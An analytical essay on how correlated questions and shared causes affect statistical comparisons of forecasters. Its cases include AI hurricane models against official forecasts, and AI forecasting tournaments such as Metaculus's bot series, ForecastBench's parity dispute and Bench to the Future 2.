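Forecasts for the same storm often share an error, because the same winds steer the storm from one forecast to the next. If the 216 forecasts came from 30 storms of equal length, and the score differences within a storm had a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much information as 75 independent forecasts. Alet, Andersson and colleagues allow for this with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole storms 1,000 times. This treats the storms as independent, but two storms in the same ocean at the same time can be subject to the same large-scale winds.

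They score the predicted position with the energy score, because a position is a joint forecast of two numbers, latitude and longitude. The comparisons include a forecast only if every model predicted that the storm would still exist. A referee objected that this rule favours cautious models that miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and suggested reporting how many of the storms each model predicted.

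A resident wants to know whether dangerous winds will arrive at any time in the next few days, and the chance of that depends on how winds at different times are correlated. Suppose a town has a 5% chance of hurricane-force winds in each of six consecutive periods. The overall chance is 5% if a slow storm would affect all six periods, but 30% if a fast one would affect only one. The supplement tests both these cumulative probabilities and those for single moments. The AI model's probabilities were more reliable than those from ENS, and at many forecast ranges they were substantially more valuable for deciding whether to take precautions.

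The model has also run live since June 2025, so the results cannot have leaked into its training data. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season. The center's own review, quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), was more reserved and described DeepMind's advantage as slightly better performance at short range. For the eastern Pacific, though, The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports the center as saying that DeepMind's model beat the official forecast from two to five days ahead.

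*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (Local 10, September 2026), reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the season through September 6 were better than the official ones by up to 30% at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in preliminary figures from mid-October.

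*Hurricane season wrap-up* (NOAA, 2026) counts only ten named Atlantic storms in the full season, one of which became a hurricane, compared with averages of 14 and seven. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. If an analyst counted the storms on which each forecaster did better, DeepMind would need to win 21 of the 30 across both basins for its lead to be significant at the 5% level, or nine of the ten in the Atlantic alone. For five-day forecasts the test would be weaker still, because storms that don't last that long don't count.

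The Atlantic's one hurricane, Isaias, shows how a single storm can dominate the figures. Lowry reports that the main European and American physics-based ensembles put its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead, and had by far the best energy scores. But the physics-based models made related mistakes in successive forecasts, so the dozens of scores for Isaias are closer to one independent observation than to dozens.

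Average error also leaves out how a forecast changes over time. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average track error, but the early ones jumped around while the official forecasts shifted steadily east. The Hurricane Center deliberately smooths its forecasts, at some loss of accuracy, because people struggle to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. This makes its revisions somewhat predictable, which Gelman and colleagues would count as a flaw in an election forecast.

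James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled the 2026 track comparisons. A company founded by Wallace Hogsett, the center's former science officer, analyzed Isaias. Both men are co-authors of the *Nature* paper, so these checks aren't fully independent of DeepMind. But the forecasts and the storms' actual tracks are public, so others can repeat the comparisons.

The best evidence that the advantage will last is that it has appeared in different seasons. The model beat ENS on the 2023 and 2024 storms, and it had smaller track errors than the official forecasts at most ranges in both 2025 and 2026. There was a very strong El Niño in 2026 but none in 2025, so a single climate pattern is unlikely to explain the results.

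## How AI forecasting tournaments handle correlated questions

AI forecasting tournaments accumulate independent evidence slowly, as election forecasting does and weather forecasting does not. An organiser can write hundreds of questions in a week, but they all resolve over the same few months, and getting a fresh sample means waiting another few months. Most organisers still calculate their error bars as if the questions were independent. Metaculus tried to account for the correlation in 2024, but it seems to have since dropped at least part of its method.

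### Metaculus's question weights

In July 2024 Metaculus began a series of tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to forecast without human help. The first tournament had over 300 yes-or-no questions. Ten professional forecasters were due to answer 100 of them so that Metaculus could compare the bots with people.

While that tournament was still running, Metaculus explained how it would deal with correlated questions. Its example was a group of 15 questions, one per country, on whether the country would confirm an infection with one strain of mpox, a viral disease, by the end of the year. If the disease spreads, many countries will report cases, and if it stays contained, most will report none. The group is therefore worth more than one independent question but fewer than 15.

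Under the scheme, an independent question has a weight of 1. Each question in a group of N linked questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 and 2, has a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Three linked questions therefore get 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and the 15 mpox questions would get 0.25 each, or 3.75 in total. If Metaculus asks the same question again later, the second version gets a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, partly because bots can copy other people's earlier forecasts. For questions that are similar but not logically linked, such as Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's favourability ratings, the staff used their judgment. About 40% of the questions kept a weight of 1, and the rest got between 0.4 and 0.6.

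The weights changed the leaderboard a lot. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms that now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concluded that the rankings were very noisy, which seems right, but we can't tell from the shifts whether the weighted ranking was more accurate.

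Metaculus compares a bot with the professionals using a weighted t-test. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation of the score differences divided by the square root of the total weight, so three linked questions count as 1.5 observations. If the score differences have the correlation implied by the weights, this standard error is exactly right and the weights also minimise the variance. If the true correlation is higher, the standard error is too small.

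Metaculus checked the t-test with a weighted bootstrap, which draws individual questions with probability proportional to their weights. The number of draws equals the sum of the weights. Unlike a cluster bootstrap, this method doesn't keep linked questions together. Both the t-test and the bootstrap take the weights as given, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the weights are correct. The results also didn't agree very closely; for one bot, the t-test gave an interval from −14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. Metaculus had expected the bootstrap to be more cautious, and chose the t-test as its standard method.

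### The correlation behind the formula

We can find the correlation the formula implies by setting a group's total weight equal to its effective sample size, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], and solving for r. The last column of the table gives a comparison explained below.

| Linked questions | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation | Worth if all are thresholds for one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
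| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 63 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The implied correlation falls as the group grows, although adding a question doesn't make the others less related. With a constant correlation of 0.5, no group could count as more than 2 independent questions. The formula gives more than 2 for a group of five and rises without limit, reaching about 10 for a group of a thousand.

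Metaculus doesn't derive the formula, but the logarithm can naturally be read as a rough measure of how much there is to predict. For example, three thresholds divide the possible values of a number into four intervals, and identifying one of the four takes log₂ 4 = 2 yes-or-no answers. The logarithm doesn't measure how precisely the average score measures skill.

For thresholds, we can calculate the second quantity directly. Suppose the N + 1 intervals are equally likely, and one forecaster's probability is higher than the other's by the same amount at every threshold. The group then counts as 2N/(N + 1) independent questions, as shown in the last column. This equals Metaculus's weight for three questions. For larger groups it never exceeds 2, because a single number determines all the answers.

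The largest group in the 2024 tournament had six questions, so the excess weight did little harm. It would matter more in a group of 15 or 60. The formula also doesn't account for how strongly the questions in a group are linked, and it treats separate groups as independent even if one election affects them all. Metaculus acknowledges that the method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions.

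Still, rough weights are probably better than none when a tournament has many small groups. They also reduce, but don't remove, the reward for betting on a shared cause, which is the problem Paleka and colleagues raise.

### Why the weights must come first

An organiser has to fix question weights before the outcomes are known. Metaculus's reason is that once the results are in, someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer. It planned to assign weights when questions launched, starting with the next tournament.

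Setting weights after questions resolve can also reward dishonest forecasts. Organisers notice a link between questions most easily after it has surprised them, so they will be tempted to reduce the weight of a group of questions that forecasters got wrong. Suppose forecasters know that an organiser will halve a question's weight if an unlikely event happens, and leave it alone otherwise. Missing the event would then carry half the usual penalty, so someone who believes it has a 10% chance would get the best expected Brier score by reporting 5.3%, which means the weighted score is no longer proper.

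### The spring 2026 result

The fifth tournament ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus selected the best bots by their results on the other questions, combined them into a team, and compared the team with the combined forecast of the professionals. The team was therefore not selected and tested on the same data.

The bots' average score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, it was −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the difference in log scores. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less.

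It is unclear whether Metaculus still used question weights for this comparison. The analysis follows the 2024 method "generally" and mentions weights only to call one histogram unweighted. On the individual leaderboard, dividing the winning bot's total score of 5,442.02 by its average of 18.896 gives 288, the number of questions it answered. Under the 2024 method, this division would give the sum of the weights, which would be smaller if any of the questions had reduced weights. The same check gives whole numbers for the other leading bots. So every question on that leaderboard seems to have counted fully, but the team comparison could have been different.

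Small groups of correlated questions wouldn't change the main conclusions much. If the 99 questions came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between score differences in the same group, the design effect would be 2, and the interval would widen from [−4.87, 2.37] to [−6.4, 3.9]. The professionals' lead in 2025 would stay significant up to a design effect of about 5.4.

The spring result doesn't establish that bots and professionals are equally good. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Judging by the width of the interval, Metaculus would need about 1,700 independent questions, or about 17 tournaments of 99 questions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25.

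### How ForecastBench compares people who answered different questions

ForecastBench now gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions that a program generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict records. The systems submit one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one per resolution date.

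The answers to some dataset questions have an obvious common cause. For example, some questions in Karger and colleagues' original set ask whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due. If that day is unusually hot, the answer is more likely to be no for every station and later date.

New AI systems face different questions from those people answered in 2024, so the organisers adjust each score for question difficulty. For dataset questions, Bastani and colleagues use a two-way fixed-effects model, which estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. A bad score on a question that was hard for everyone therefore lowers a forecaster's adjusted score only slightly. Like the mixed-effects model for capability evaluations, this model has no term for questions that suit one forecaster better than another.

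For market questions, the main leaderboard subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. For example, suppose the price was 50% and the forecaster said 60%. If the event happened, the forecaster scored 0.16 and the market 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.09. If it didn't happen, the forecaster scored 0.36 and the market again scored 0.25, so the adjusted score is +0.11.

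Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's removes the effect of surprises that hit both equally, but the differences are still correlated when the forecaster departs from the market in the same direction on related questions. A forecaster who says 60% on twenty questions about the same election, where the market says 50%, will tend to beat the market on most of them or lose to it on most of them.

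ForecastBench publishes the results as a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so higher is better. With one question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which isn't a proper score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) states that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a reader pointed out in a comment that producing the same ranking doesn't make it proper.

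When questions are correlated, the index can reward forecasters for overstating the chances of the likelier outcome, because its square root softens the penalty for a very bad result. In the example of a hundred policies that depend on one election, a forecaster who believes 60% has an expected index of about 51.6 for saying 60% and 52.1 for saying 70%. This problem disappears with many independent questions, because luck hardly changes the average Brier score. The square root doesn't affect who ranks above whom on the leaderboard, but it matters if anyone pays or trains forecasters according to the index.

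### The parity dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best AI entry, a system from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

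A p-value of 0.41 shows only that the test didn't detect a difference. Tests with a small effective sample often miss real differences. To support a claim of parity, the organisers would need an interval that excludes any gap large enough to matter. The Institute was fairly careful about this, noting that many of the intervals overlapped substantially and that the comparison relied on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

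Eight days later, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. It also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. This complaint is only partly fair, because Karger and colleagues moved them into a group stage about halfway through the nine days, where they could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions.

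Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It offers the superforecasters' record on US interest rates as better evidence of human skill, reporting that they have consistently beaten the market. It also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. But the Federal Reserve normally makes eight decisions a year, and neighbouring ones depend on the same inflation and employment figures, so that test also has a small effective sample.

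In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market instead of with each other. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The two that came closest to doing significantly better were Cassi's entry, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters, with −0.0173. Both were significant at the 5% level without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for them because other people had singled them out beforehand.

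The 442 poor results are not fully independent, because all the entries draw on the same pool of questions and each score has the market's score subtracted from it. If market prices happened to be unusually accurate in those two years, every entry would look worse.

The market questions provide little evidence about whether Cassi and the superforecasters are at parity. Cassi leads by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the benchmark would need more than 50 times as many independent questions for both Cassi and the superforecasters.

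Dominus also shows how the published index can mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited a human lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, one point behind Cassi, though their forecasts hadn't changed and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. The index fell because it adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, which had risen by 37%.

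### Everything the humans forecast on one day

The superforecasters' forecasts were all due on 21 July 2024. Dominus counts 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, along with 521 dataset questions. The human set had only 200 questions, 90 from markets and 110 from datasets, so the 521 must count each resolution date separately. Each dataset question had up to five dates that had already passed. If two scores for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 521 scores carry about as much information as 174 independent ones, before accounting for correlation between different questions.

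The overall score gives equal weight to the market average and the dataset average, so each of the 57 market scores counts about nine times as much as a dataset score.

The US election is the most obvious common cause. Joe Biden withdrew from the race on the day the forecasts were due. Karger and colleagues report that 335 of the 6,402 usable questions in their question bank were about politics and governance, but neither they nor the Institute, Good Judgment or Dominus count how many depended on the election. An analyst could find out by reading the 57 questions, which are public.

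A few correlated questions could be enough to make the superforecasters' margin over the market statistically insignificant. The margin's 95% interval, from −0.0354 to −0.0016, only just excludes zero, and a design effect of about 1.21 would widen it enough to include zero. Nine election questions among the 57 would be enough to cause this if the correlation between their score differences were 0.2 and the other questions were independent.

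Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume independent questions and may overstate confidence, but they were somewhat reassured because the questions came from many fields and sources. That reassurance is reasonable for their original finding that superforecasters beat the best language model, because the p-value was below 0.001 and such a result stays significant up to a design effect of about 2.8. It doesn't apply to the 2026 dispute, where the margins are far smaller.

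### Large question sets from a single quarter

AI can now write forecasting questions, so tournaments could try to offset correlation by asking many more of them. Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch built a system that generated 14,073 draft questions from 2,000 news articles and 500 written explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. After checks for quality and duplicates, the system kept 1,499.

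A language model also checked the questions for variety by comparing random pairs on the same topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and none as duplicates. But this check measures whether two questions are about the same thing, and the outcomes of questions about different things can still share a cause. One question asked whether the US government would shut down for at least five days, and another asked whether states would pay to keep national parks open during a shutdown. The shutdown that followed also stopped the collection of data needed for a third question.

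The 1,499 questions fall into 12 topics, ranging in size from regulation (337 questions) to elections (29). If score differences within a topic had a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect would be 2.8, and the set would provide about as much information as 536 independent questions. Nobody has reported the actual correlation, which could be close to zero for a topic as broad as regulation and much higher for the Gaza negotiations.

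One possible cause affects every topic. Bosse and colleagues noticed that plans announced by big institutions almost never happen within three months. Only 29% of the questions resolved yes, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. An average error like this adds its square to the Brier score, here between 0.006 and 0.016, while the gap between the two best models was 0.015. In a quarter when more plans went ahead, the models that leaned most towards yes would be penalized less, and the ranking could change even if the models were no better or worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

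In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) turned 1,417 of these questions into a reusable test called Bench to the Future 2. AI agents research each question in a frozen collection of web pages from before the outcome, so researchers can test new agents without waiting for new events. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.143 and GPT-5.4 with 0.151.

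Liptay and colleagues report that the test can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score, but this depends on which forecasters are being compared. When they compared their own best system with an average of four agents, the interval extended about 0.005 either side of the estimated difference. For Opus against Gemini, it extended about 0.01 either side because the two disagreed more. The Opus–Gemini interval ran from 0.002 to 0.021, and a correlation of about 0.003 between score differences on the same topic would be enough to make it include zero. The interval for Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 would still exclude zero with a correlation of up to about 0.03.

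Rerunning the agents shows how much their forecasts vary because of chance in their research and reasoning. On 38% of 200 hard questions, eight runs of the Opus agent produced forecasts on both sides of 50%. But every run is scored against the same outcomes, so reruns can't show how the agents would have done in another quarter. Results on this test also don't independently confirm those of Bosse and colleagues, because the questions are the same.

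Liptay and colleagues list as a limitation that their questions cover a single period, and warn that their best system may be overfitted to them. Live tournaments can test for such overfitting. FutureSearch (2026) developed its bot mostly on questions that had already resolved, and reports that the bot was leading 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament at the time of writing. This lead is better evidence of lasting skill than results on another thousand questions about late 2025 would be.

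### What each bootstrap redraws

A benchmark that resamples whole events, topics or periods would at least account for the correlation within them. The live benchmark Prophet Arena uses prediction markets as questions and groups them into events, some with several markets. Documentation for its code, AI Prophet's *bootstrap*, describes an option to average the scores for each event and resample whole events, but the default is to resample single markets. If each event has five markets whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the default interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

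| Analysis | What the bootstrap redraws | Allowance for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2024 | Single questions, by weight | Draws fewer questions |
| Karger and colleagues | Score differences between two forecasters | Assumes questions are independent |
| Dominus | Each entry's market questions | None |
| Bosse and colleagues | Question results | None described |
| Liptay and colleagues | Question results | None described |
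| AI Prophet | Single markets, or events as an option | Only if redrawing events |

In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute gives bootstrap p-values but doesn't specify what it resampled. None of these methods resamples periods, and most couldn't, because they cover only one period.

### More questions or more periods

With more questions from one quarter, we can better determine who forecast that quarter best. But the more the forecasters' relative skill varies between periods, the less those results help us predict who will do better next time.

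Suppose forecaster A's long-run advantage over B is 0.010 in Brier score and varies between periods with a standard deviation of 0.010. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18, about the same as for Opus and Gemini on Bench to the Future 2. The table gives A's chance of finishing ahead, assuming the questions are independent apart from the effect of their shared period.

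| Total questions | All from 1 period | Spread over 4 periods | Spread over 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| 1,500 | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| 15,000 | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |

With one period, A's chance cannot exceed 84%, however many questions there are. Spreading 400 questions over 12 monthly periods raises it slightly above 84%.

The variation of 0.010 is only an illustration, and the usual checks of a leaderboard's stability don't measure it. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, split the questions in each ForecastBench round into random halves and found that the rankings by Brier score were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.87. But both halves cover the same months, so a model that leaned the right way on an election by luck would tend to gain in both. Shared causes like this can make a ranking look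 more reliable than it is.

Comparing rankings between rounds would be more informative, and ForecastBench already has the data. Dominus's analysis covers 33 rounds since July 2024. Neighbouring rounds overlap because market questions can stay open for months, so an analyst would have to group rounds into longer periods. Grouping by quarter would give about eight periods for a model that took part throughout, but few models do because developers usually replace them much sooner. Dominus had only one round for the superforecasters.
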